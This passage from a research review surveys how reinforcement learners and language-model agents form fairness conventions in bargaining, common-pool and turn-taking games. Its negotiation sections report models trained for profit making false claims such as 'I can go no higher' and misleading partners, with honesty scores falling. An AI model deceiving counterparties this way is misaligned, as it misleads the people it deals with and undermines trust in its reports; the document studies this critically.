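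The table compares agents that move at random with Q-learners that see only the agents' current positions. *The Coordination Gap*, a companion study by Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), defines reward fairness as the lowest total reward received by any agent divided by the highest.

| Agents | Reward fairness, Q-learners | CALT, Q-learners | CALT, random | Share of reward collected, Q-learners | Share of reward collected, random |
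|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 67% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 52% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 46% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 41% | 44% |

With two agents, one came to win every time. In larger groups the rewards were nearly equal, but the agents took turns less than random agents did. Rewards can be equal here without turn-taking, because agents that arrive together earn the same small amount.

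Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that conventional measures conceal the failure. This is true of reward fairness, but looking at efficiency as well would have revealed a problem, because the Q-learners collected less of the available reward than random agents in every group size.

The experiments are also weaker evidence about Q-learning than the comparison with chance suggests. Agents that see only positions start every round in the same state, so once they stop exploring and their policies are fixed, the same agents win each time. *The Coordination Gap* claims that such agents could represent a rota, but they would have to keep changing their policies to follow one. A neural-network version tested with three agents had the same limitation and did no better.

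Other agents also saw who had won the previous round. This is enough information to follow a fixed rota of any length, because each agent only has to know whose turn comes before its own. This memory raised CALT from 0.016 to 0.048 with ten agents but made almost no difference with two or three, and all the groups stayed below chance. Lack of practice may explain the result for pairs, which played only 1,000 rounds, a hundredth of the number that Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's agents needed. It is less convincing for groups of ten, which played more than 385,000 rounds.

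### One agent that always loses

Large groups can coordinate very well without a rota. In the minority game, an odd number of agents repeatedly choose whether to go to a bar, and those who make the less popular choice win a point. With 101 agents, at most 50 can win in any round.

In *Optimal coordination of resources*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2023) had Q-learners play this game and gave them the previous round's attendance at the bar. With a low learning rate, a high discount factor and moderate exploration, attendance settled at 50 or 51, the best possible result. Fifty agents always went, fifty never went, and the remaining one switched at random. That agent lost every time because whichever side it joined became the majority.

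The other 100 agents each won half the time, because the last agent's random choice of side decided whose turn it was to win. None of the 100 could gain by switching sides, since that would put it permanently in the majority, and the last agent couldn't win by switching either. The pattern is therefore a division convention. An occasional mistake by another agent could give the last agent a point, but any preference it formed as a result soon faded.

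A fair rota would give every agent 50/101, about 0.495 points per round. Excluding one agent therefore gains the other 100 only 0.005 points each, while the excluded agent loses its whole share. One minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of equality, is still 0.99 out of 1 even though one agent gets nothing.

The group coordinated well only when agents explored a moderate amount. With almost no exploration, it usually got stuck in repeating cycles of attendance, and with too much, it coordinated worse than agents tossing coins. The range of exploration that worked hardly changed with group size, up to 1,001 agents.

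The permanent loser seems to result from the learning method rather than the game. In their review of reinforcement learning in games, Zheng and colleagues describe policy-based learners that directly adjust their probability of going, using only past payoffs. Each agent keeps choosing almost at random, but attendance stays fairly steady without fixed roles. According to the review, earlier Q-learners that considered only their own past actions had too little information to coordinate, so attendance swung widely.

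### When do turns emerge without help?

Two learners can learn to take turns without help if they remember the last outcome and have enough patience and practice. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, two copies of AIξ, an idealised learner that predicts its partner's moves from the history of play, also learned to alternate in the Battle of the Sexes.

An agent that can remember past rounds won't necessarily use that memory to take turns. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) paired GPT-4, now an older language model, with a partner that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, so the two failed to coordinate in half the rounds.

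In larger groups, agents must also settle on an order. If it doesn't matter who starts, two agents have only one possible rota, but ten have 362,880. None of these experiments with learners let the agents discuss an order, but communication might help, as might numbering the agents in advance.

A shared signal can replace memory. Even Roth-Erev learners can form one habit for odd days and another for even days if both agents see whether the date is odd or even and keep separate weights for each. The signal doesn't guarantee a fair result, though. If chance decides separately which agent wins on each kind of day, the same agent will win on both half the time. With ten equally common signals, the chance that one agent wins on all of them falls to 1 in 512, but the agents will split them exactly five and five only about a quarter of the time.

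## Do language-model agents develop fair divisions or bring them from their training data?

The Q-learners in earlier sections began with no experience and learned only from their payoffs. A language model has been trained on text about fairness and haggling before its first game, and probably also on text about the ultimatum game and how people play it. If two language models split 100 points evenly in the first round, they can't have learned to do so by playing each other.

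Language-model agents that offer an even split may have recalled that people usually offer about half, or worked out from the rules that a lower offer is risky. It is rarely possible to tell which from the outcome alone. In the Nash demand game, asking for half is both the most familiar answer and the best reply to a partner that asks for half. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes this game, with 100 tokens to divide, in a comparison of models from several providers. Even if both agents in every pair demanded 50 tokens, the result would fit either explanation.

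A third explanation is that researchers often pair a model with a copy of itself, which can produce even splits without any concern for fairness. Two copies with the same instructions will tend to make the same demand, and half is the largest demand that both can receive. This is the extreme case of Skyrms's model, in which agents meet only others with the same strategy. Unless something distinguishes the copies, as colours did for the agents of Axtell and colleagues, an even split is the easiest efficient outcome for them to reach.

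### Testing for recall

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found that models often recognised a game even when it was disguised to prevent this. When tic-tac-toe was presented as a puzzle about a magic square, the models seemed to infer the original game from the rules, and could then have used moves they remembered.

Changing the payoffs is a stronger test, because a remembered answer may then be wrong. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), models solved textbook games perfectly but did much worse on games with newly generated payoffs. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered their success from 34 to 10 per cent on games with two choices per player, which suggests they were copying a pattern rather than calculating.

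A model can also learn fairness after pretraining, during the training that turns it into an assistant. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests models on 10,050 decisions by people, 1,788 of them in a bargaining game. It concludes that this later training shifts models towards what people ought to do and away from what they actually do. An even offer from a model could therefore reflect what its trainers approved of.

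### When refusing pays 40 points

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the ultimatum game so that refusing an offer earned 40 points instead of nothing. He tested twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on a single graphics card, on fixed offers of between 10 and 50 points out of 100. A responder maximising its points should refuse an offer of 37 and accept one of 45. A responder that has only memorised the human habit of refusing offers below about a third of the total would accept 37 and earn 3 points less than by refusing.

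Only R1-Distill, the one model of the twelve that its developers had trained to reason, put its threshold in the right place. In the altered game, it refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. In the altered game it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which looks very much like the human threshold from its training data. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10 when refusing would have earned it 40. Two other models refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where accepting always pays.

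The proposers looked much fairer. In the ordinary game, seven of the twelve models offered between 47 and 51 points on average. But because each model played both roles, a model that always offered about half never had to respond to an offer of 33 or 37, so we can't tell from its even splits whether it would have refused a lower offer. R1-Distill, which responded best to the payoffs, offered only 20 points. It is a single small model, but its result doesn't support the idea that models will make fairer offers as they get better at reasoning.

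*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gives another reason to suspect that models are recalling patterns from their training data. Most of the models it tested refused unfair offers more often under prompts that induced sadness or disgust, as people do in some experiments. The paper suggests this may be because the ultimatum game is so widely studied that its effects are well represented in that data.

If models learned from play as people do, their behaviour should change over repeated rounds in the same way. Bin Tareaf tested this with a public-goods game, in which four players decide how much to put into a common pool. People start by contributing about half their points and then give less and less. In the first round, eight of eleven models were close to the human average, but by the tenth round none were. Seven had increased their contributions, three ended where they began, and one had cut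 back.

Bin Tareaf altered the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game because their partner can no longer retaliate, but in this version defecting only lost the model points. The model seems to have reproduced a pattern from its training data about how such games end.

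These small models seem to bring human opening moves with them but not to learn afterward as people do. Details that should not matter also change their behavior. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the ordinary dilemma by 58 percentage points. These results don't show how the largest current models would behave.

### Conventions in model populations

A population of models might develop something new even if each model brings its opening moves from training. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) with a naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name. Shared conventions formed, and the population could come to favour a particular name even though its members showed no preference in their first interaction. The bias appeared once agents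 had different memories of past meetings. The researchers also found these effects in models without the later fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might be reproducing naming experiments described in their training data. Bin Tareaf tested this with 24 agents and a list of ten names. When every agent saw the names in the same order, all of the first twenty meetings produced a match in the five models whose records he examined, always on the first name in the list, which seemed to support the objection. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, the same models needed 75 to 129 meetings to establish a convention, instead of 50, the fewest his test could detect.

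The agents therefore had to coordinate through interaction, but their training still helped them a lot. They settled on the same name as before, and far sooner than agents in the classical naming model, who have no built-in preferences and take about 2,076 meetings. A shared preference helps when everyone benefits from choosing the same thing, but it would not help two agents decide who gets 60 coins and who gets 40, because both would lean towards the same demand.

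In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes tested whether agents' behavior changes across generations. Each agent started with 10 units and met others at random. In each meeting, a donor gave up some units and the recipient got twice that amount. The best-performing half of the agents survived, and new agents saw strategies from the previous generation. As in the prisoner's dilemma, generosity can last only if donors consider how recipients have acted before.

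Cooperation grew more among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than among copies of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. These 2024 models are long out of date, but the comparison is still informative because all three were presumably trained on a great deal of text about cooperation, yet their populations developed differently.

### Sharing a lake

GovSim, the simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), tests language models on a common-pool game. In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish double each month, up to the limit, so a full lake refills if each agent takes 10 tons. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, and that the rest failed mostly because they did not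 reason about the long-term consequences of their catches.

Agents that weren't trained on text can also learn to preserve this lake. *Kant-Q* (2026) uses GovSim's settings for learners like the Q-learners of earlier sections. The lake survived all twelve months and the agents caught 113 tons each on average, but their equality score was only 0.70 out of 1. With a second method, which learns a single action for all the agents, each caught 120 tons. Those catches were equal because the method doesn't allow agents to behave differently. Copies of one language model may also behave alike, so equal catches in GovSim are weak evidence of a norm of fairness.

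Later versions of GovSim make the agents' situation harder. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write harvest rules as short computer programs and vote on them. In one setting, where fishing can't support all five agents, they readily drafted rules that would save the group by removing a member, but almost never passed them. Refusing to expel anyone seems fair, but if the fish stock then collapses, all five lose. The paper also reports that researchers could steer the agents' willingness to make such sacrifices.

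### How copies of the same model bargain

Recent models have produced nearly even splits in bargaining over prices. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had copies of the same model bargain as buyer and seller. Suppose a buyer would pay up to \$2 for a bag of rice and a seller would accept as little as \$1. Trading gains them \$1 in total, which a price of \$1.50 divides evenly. For up to six rounds, each sends a message and names a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint between the two. This is close to a demand game with several attempts, except that the players share whatever neither claimed.

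The table shows the buyer's average share of the possible gain, as a percentage.

| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9 | 70.1 | 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4 | 69.4 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3 | 66.1 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 59.2 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1 | 58.3 | 34.5 |

When both sides knew both limits, all five models came fairly close to an even split, possibly because either side could calculate the midpoint. When only one side knew both limits, the uninformed side did better, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the uninformed side makes an ambitious offer and the informed side makes concessions towards it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, agents correctly worked out what their partners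 wanted, but those that knew more tended to concede without getting enough in return.

The informed agents tried to exploit their advantage by misleading their partners, but they still ended up with less than half. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means claims that are misleading but technically true.

### What training on negotiation does

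When researchers train a language model to negotiate by reinforcement learning, they usually reward it for its own share of the gain. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from an untrained copy of itself. If the buyer's budget was \$50 and the seller's cost was \$30, a price of \$35 earned the buyer a reward of 0.75. A failed deal earned nothing, and an offer above the budget earned −1.

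The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. The seller began to walk away, and for a while they often failed to reach a deal. The buyer then raised its opening offers somewhat and made more deals. In the last phase it lowered them again, but kept the seller talking and still reached a deal in about 90 per cent of negotiations. Its share of the gain on completed deals rose from 24 per cent before training to 84 per cent after.

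In one example, the trained buyer had a budget of \$56. It opened at \$10 and later offered \$30, telling the seller, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. Liu and colleagues describe this as persuasion, but the statement was false, and nothing in the reward discouraged it.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured the effect on honesty directly by training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as a buyer or a seller, with its own share of the gain as the reward. Training a buyer that knew both sides' price limits lowered the price by about 45 per cent of the possible gain. Training a seller raised it by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the algorithm. With one algorithm, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so an untrained buyer lost money on average. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers.

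The evidence that training produces hard bargaining is stronger than the evidence that it produces deception, because prices are objective, whereas the honesty scores depend on another language model's judgement. In an example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the model's messages remained bland after training and only its offers changed. Still, the honesty scores fell without any reward for lying, so a designer can't assume that a model trained for profit will stay honest.

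When one model learned to play both roles against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour instead of returning to an even split. In the settings where only one side knew both limits, the agents also made fewer deals, which reduced the total gain by up to 14 per cent of what was available. Unlike the Q-learners of Zheng and colleagues, which often reached even splits, these language models had no memory of earlier negotiations.

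Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to harder bargaining. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models first to imitate negotiations between copies of a stronger model, and then with reinforcement learning. Imitation raised the 8-billion-parameter model's share as a buyer facing GPT-4.1 from 22 to 41 per cent, but reinforcement learning lowered it to 20 per cent. After imitation, the 14-billion-parameter model became so selective as a seller that the proportion of deals it closed with GPT-4.1 fell from 97 to 49 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99 per cent.

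Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave nothing for walking away and usually something for a deal. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu's buyer also got nothing for walking away from a profitable deal but still learned to hold out. Other differences may have mattered. Much of the reward in Bergemann's experiment was for using the software correctly, and the opponent was GPT-4.1 rather than a copy of the model being trained.

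An agent can also gain more than its partner loses. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained Gemma 4 models as sellers in negotiations over contracts with seven to ten terms. Some terms mattered more to one side than to the other, so both could gain by trading one for another. At the lower of two learning rates, the buyer lost 88 per cent as much as the seller gained with the 12-billion-parameter model, and 93 per cent with the 31-billion-parameter one. At three times that rate, the figures were 55 and 48 per cent, and the combined payoff rose. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model only once at each rate, so the difference could partly be luck.

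At the higher rate, both sellers usually proposed about six terms in their first message, which they had rarely done before training. This may have helped them, because language-model buyers are easily swayed by opening offers. Tabacof and Joglekar cite *Magentic Marketplace*, a 2025 study in which buyers in a simulated market favoured the first proposal they received.

Many developers train agents to bargain hard, because an agent that gives way too easily is a poor representative. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that leading models tended to reveal private information and give in after little resistance. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling task. When the model acted as a buyer, the share of its opening offers that were below its target price rose from 3 per cent before training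 to 78 per cent afterwards.

### Do stronger models take more from weaker ones?

Stronger negotiators take larger shares, although their role matters too. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five models from 2025 played each other and themselves. Neither side knew the other's limit, and the seller named the first price. The table shows average shares of the gain when a deal was possible and the two sides reached one.

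| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% |

As a seller, o3 took 88 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer. It opened at about three times its own cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded enough to close 96 per cent of possible deals. It also pushed some opponents into deals that lost them money. When no profitable deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5 per cent of negotiations.

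When two copies of o3 bargained, they split the gain 68 to 32 in the seller's favour, whereas two copies of DeepSeek-V3 came close to an even split. Newer models can divide the gain just as unevenly. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 buy from another copy of GPT-5.4, the buyer got only 18 per cent of the possible gain. The nearly even splits in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments therefore depend on the bargaining rules and on what each side knows, and don't show that recent models prefer equality in general.

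Other studies also find that stronger models gain more. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), models with more parameters got better prices both as buyers and as sellers, and the choice of seller model affected the outcome more than the choice of buyer model. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, buyers using the most capable models recognised and took advantage of a seller's impatience, while buyers using the weakest models left some of the available gain unclaimed.

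Bargaining strength also depends on factors other than model size. Liu's trained buyer earned 41 per cent of the possible gain against the GPT-5.4 seller, more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. In Tabacof and Joglekar's experiments, the trained 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.60 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.50 for GPT-5.6-Terra. It had already scored 0.53 before training.

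## Do the conventions survive unfamiliar partners and new games?

Agents that learn a convention together learn about each other as well as the game. Suppose two populations divide cakes in the Nash demand game, and each meeting has a host and a guest. In the first population, hosts have learned to demand 70 per cent and guests 30. In the second, the demands are reversed. Everyone plays each role half the time, so agents in both populations average 50 per cent of the cake.

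When the two populations mix, a host from the first and a guest from the second demand 140 per cent between them, so both get nothing. A host from the second and a guest from the first demand only 60 per cent, so they get 30 each and waste the rest. An agent that averages 50 per cent within its own population averages 15 against the other population, although neither is greedier.

The equal split works better with unfamiliar partners because it is the same for hosts and guests. Populations that separately settled on demanding half can mix without loss. But an agent that demands half still does badly among agents with a different convention. In the first population, it gets 50 as a host and nothing as a guest, an average of 25.

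Most of the even splits and reciprocal strategies in earlier sections come from self-play, where agents meet only the partners they trained with. Self-play shows that a convention is stable, but not whether other agents would recognise it. Researchers test this with cross-play, in which they pair agents that were trained separately.

### When two fair rules clash

Agents can fail to cooperate even if each follows a rule most people would call fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, consider two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them. Their simplest example is a lopsided version of the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently,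 both get nothing.

They could also toss a coin that both can see and go to whichever concert it picks, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. Each of the three options is best by one standard of fairness.

| Standard | Bach (4 and 1) | Stravinsky (2 and 2) | Coin toss (3 and 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Largest smaller payoff | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Largest product | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

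In the ordinary version of the game, where the payoffs are 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, tossing a coin to choose the concert satisfies all three standards. The standards also rule out some outcomes. Payoffs of 15 and 10, for example, have a larger total, minimum and product than payoffs of 1 and 11. Fair-minded designers can therefore disagree only in a limited range of cases, but an agent still gets nothing if it insists on a different concert from its partner.

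Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA, the opponent-shaping method, and a form of tit-for-tat that learns one policy for maximising a chosen standard of joint welfare and another for punishing a partner that departs from it. In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game played on a grid, separately trained agents typically cooperated, because there was only one sensible way to do so.

In the lopsided games, the agents did somewhat worse with strangers that pursued the same standard, and much worse with strangers that pursued a different one. LOLA agents have no explicit standard, but some pairs learned to go to the Bach concert and others to the Stravinsky concert. When agents from these two kinds of pairs were matched with each other, they often went to different concerts.

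In a second lopsided game, the disagreement also led to punishment. A red and a blue agent moved around a grid with two coins. They had to step on one coin together to collect it, while the other could be collected only by the agent of the same colour. Always collecting the shared coin gave the largest total reward but favoured one agent. Rewards were more equal if the other agent sometimes took a coin for itself. Agents trained to maximise the total treated some of these solo moves as defection and retaliated, even though their partner was following its own fair rule.

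### The price of being flexible

An obvious remedy is to let agents accept more than one standard. Stastny and colleagues gave their tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable standards. If a partner seems to be following a different standard from the set, the agent picks its own standard again at random from the set instead of punishing. If the partner's behaviour doesn't fit any standard in the set, the agent treats it as defection. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common.

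However, flexibility can put an agent at a disadvantage. If an agent accepts two standards and its partner accepts only one, they end up using the partner's. In the concert game, suppose the first player prefers the largest total and the second prefers the largest minimum. Each can insist on its own standard or accept both. If two flexible players are equally likely to settle on either concert, the average payoffs are roughly as follows.

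| | Second player insists | Second player is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First player insists | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| First player is flexible | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 |

This has the same structure as Chicken. Each designer does best to send a stubborn agent if the other's is flexible, and a flexible one if the other's is stubborn. The designers therefore still face a bargaining problem, but over the choice of agent instead of the concert. If both send a stubborn agent in the hope that the other won't, both get nothing.

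The same danger appeared in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, where greedy demands could spread once most agents were willing to take whatever was left. Flexible agents cooperate well with strangers, but stubborn strangers also earn high payoffs against them. Stastny and colleagues conclude that cooperating with many partners and resisting exploitation involve a basic trade-off.

Their experiments probably make agreement look easier than it would be in practice. The agents knew each other's payoffs, and the researchers supplied the short list of standards. A real negotiator would often have to guess whether its partner has a different idea of fairness, values the goods differently, or is bluffing.

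### Tests with strangers

Melting Pot is a collection of video games for testing whether learning agents can deal with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios. Researchers first train a group of agents on a game, then place some of them in the same game with agents they haven't met. The trained agents are the majority in some scenarios, where they must cope with a few outsiders, and the minority in others, where they must fit in with how the rest already play.

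In a 2023 contest, teams trained agents for four of these games, including Cleanup and a game about claiming territory. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios the teams hadn't seen. Eight teams scored higher than the best earlier method.

However, the score counted only what a team's own agents earned, and teams with high scores often left the unfamiliar agents with low ones. In one recorded episode of the territory game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only unfamiliar agent and then shared the land between them. An equal split would give the pair a perfect equality score of 1, but the score for all three agents would be 0.67.

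The designers of the winning entry wrote separate rules for each game, including a way to tell teammates from strangers, instead of training a learning agent. Trivedi and colleagues found that entries with hand-written rules were especially likely to do well at the strangers' expense. The top two teams also did very well in a few games and badly in others.

A reanalysis supports the suspicion that the scores didn't reflect skill at cooperation. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used labels for the social abilities each scenario calls for, such as reciprocity or following a convention. They estimated how well each entry did when a scenario called for an ability and when it didn't. The top entries stood out mainly in scenarios that called for none of the abilities. Some lower-scoring entries seemed to be better at reciprocating and following conventions.

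These estimates are rough. The researchers kept only 7 of the 16 original labels, some of which applied to few scenarios, and their model predicted the results of several entries poorly. But regardless of the model, an agent can earn a lot among strangers by adopting their convention, imposing its own or getting rid of them, and its own payoff doesn't show which it did.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest for language-model agents. It used five kinds of situation, including merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike and villages negotiating an alliance. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which faced new versions of these situations and unfamiliar partners. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1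 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used for comparison.

Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios.

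All the teams had to use Gemma 2 and could change only the code around it. Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, with 9 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Sharing a model also makes the test easier in one respect, because agents built on the same model may share many assumptions about what is fair, while agents from different developers could disagree more.

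More capable models seem to reach agreements with unfamiliar partners. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 closed nearly all its possible deals as a seller. Haggling gives agents several chances to correct incompatible demands, which the host and guest in the cake example didn't have. But o3 also took most of the gain, so agents can agree often and still divide the gain very unevenly.

Training with a wider range of partners should help, since an agent that has met only one convention has no reason to look for others. In the experiments of Weis and colleagues, agents learned to reciprocate only if they had to work out what kind of partner they had from its moves. But variety during training can't settle whether two strangers should use the convention that gives them 4 and 1 or the one that gives them 2 each.

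### Artificial agents among people who learn

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models what might happen if artificial agents with a fixed rule joined a population of people playing the ultimatum game. Only the simulated people adapt, by copying others who earn more and occasionally trying something new. Without artificial agents, their offers and the lowest offers they will accept fall to zero.

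The artificial agents try to make people fairer in two ways. As proposers, they work out the smallest offer a person would accept and offer exactly that, so people with higher thresholds earn more. As responders, they accept an offer of $p$ with probability

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta(p_c-p)}}.$$

They accept an offer of $p_c$ half the time, and a larger $\theta$ makes the cut-off sharper. In the main simulations, $p_c$ is 0.25 and artificial agents take part in 10 per cent of each person's interactions. The population can then settle into any of three patterns, depending on where it starts:

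- People offer and demand roughly what the artificial agents insist on.
- People offer nothing and accept anything, as they would without the artificial agents.
- People demand a lot but offer only enough to satisfy the artificial agents. They refuse one another's offers, so only deals with artificial agents succeed.

The third pattern arises if people's thresholds at some point exceed their offers. People then earn nothing from each other, so they adapt only to the artificial agents, which reward ever higher thresholds. Someone who lowered their threshold a little would still refuse other people's offers and get less from the artificial agents. An intervention meant to make people fairer to each other can therefore stop them from making deals with each other at all.

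The first pattern requires a sharp cut-off. Suppose everyone offers and demands $r$. Someone who offers slightly more gives away money in every deal with another person, and gains only because artificial agents refuse less often. If $\gamma$ is the fraction of interactions that involve artificial agents, the loss and the gain balance when

$$(1-r)\,f'(r) = f(r) + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.1$, the last term is 9, and the equation has a solution only if $\theta$ is above about 51. At that threshold, artificial agents accept 12 per cent of offers of 0.21 but 88 per cent of offers of 0.29. At lower values of $\theta$, people would do better by offering less to everyone, even though the artificial agents would refuse more often.

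Even when this works, the result may not be very fair. At $\theta = 100$, the equation gives offers of about 0.27, because the artificial agents reject only offers below about a quarter. When Cimpeanu and Stewart set $p_c$ to 0.5, people could settle on an equal split, and the third pattern disappeared.

The selfish pattern remained possible and is hard for a minority to change. If everyone offers nothing, a slightly higher offer loses money in deals with people, and artificial agents still refuse it almost every time. With a gentler cut-off of $\theta = 10$ and $p_c = 0.25$, small increases would bring some reward, but artificial agents would have to take part in about 62 per cent of people's interactions for raising offers from zero to be profitable.

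Real people might respond differently, especially if they knew which partners were artificial. Cimpeanu and Stewart extend the model to cover that case, and find that an artificial agent may earn more by revealing what it is or by hiding it, depending on how people react. The model also assumes that artificial agents can read people's thresholds well. The model is good evidence that a fixed rule can have several very different effects on a population that learns, but it doesn't show which effect is likely outside the model.

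### What a learned demand means in another game

A new game can disrupt a convention even if the partners stay the same. Suppose two agents have learned to demand 5 coins each from a total of 10. The table shows what happens if they keep demanding 5 each after the rules change.

| Change | Result of demanding 5 each | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| There are 20 coins | Each gets 5, and 10 go to waste | 10 each |
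| One agent gets 6 coins if they don't agree | That agent gets 5, less than it would get without a deal | 8 and 2 |
| A third agent joins and also demands 5 | The demands total 15, so all three get nothing | 3⅓ each |

The split of 8 and 2 is the Nash solution, which divides only what the agents gain by agreeing. The first agent gets its 6 coins plus half of the remaining 4. An egalitarian who compares the agents' final amounts might want them as close as possible, so the change in the rules can also create a disagreement about what is fair.

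The agents can't tell from the first game whether their convention was "take 5 coins", "take half" or "take an equal share". All three describe the same behaviour when two agents divide 10 coins. A Q-learner's table contains values only for the states and actions the agent has encountered, so it has no entry for a demand of 10. A neural network could respond to the size of the total if that were among its inputs, but if the total was always 10 in training, the network would not have learned how to respond to 20.

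Further learning may correct the mistake slowly or not at all. With 20 coins, a Roth-Erev learner that demands 5 succeeds every time, so the weight on that demand keeps growing. The basic rule doesn't reduce this weight when the demand fails, as it does every time with three agents. If the weight is 5,000 and the other demands total 10, the agent will try something else only about once in 500 rounds.

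A preference should carry over to a new game more easily than a strategy. An agent that dislikes inequality can apply that dislike to any payoffs, although it may have to relearn how to act on it. *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games* (Gueth and Napel, 2006) models how such a preference evolves when agents face several games.

### One rule for several games

Agents that learn while playing several games may form a different convention from the one they would form in any single game. Zollman (2008), in *Explaining fairness in complex environments*, studied how behaviour evolves in the Nash demand game, the ultimatum game and a combination of the two. Fair behaviour was more likely to evolve in the combined game than in either game alone, although we might have expected its likelihood to fall between the two.

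A simple example suggests how combining games could help. Suppose an agent uses the same number of coins as its demand in the demand game, the amount it keeps as a proposer and the least it accepts as a responder. In the ultimatum game alone, a responder among fair proposers loses nothing by becoming willing to accept less than 5 coins, and this eventually lets selfish proposers spread. But if lowering its threshold to 4 also lowers its demand in the demand game, it gets 4 coins there instead of 5, which favors agents that still refuse less than 5.

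*Learning Across Games* (Mengel, 2008) explains why agents might use one rule for different games, assuming only that distinguishing more games takes slightly more effort. Two players repeatedly face a game drawn at random from a fixed set. They use Roth-Erev learning to learn both which games to treat as the same and what to do in each group of games.

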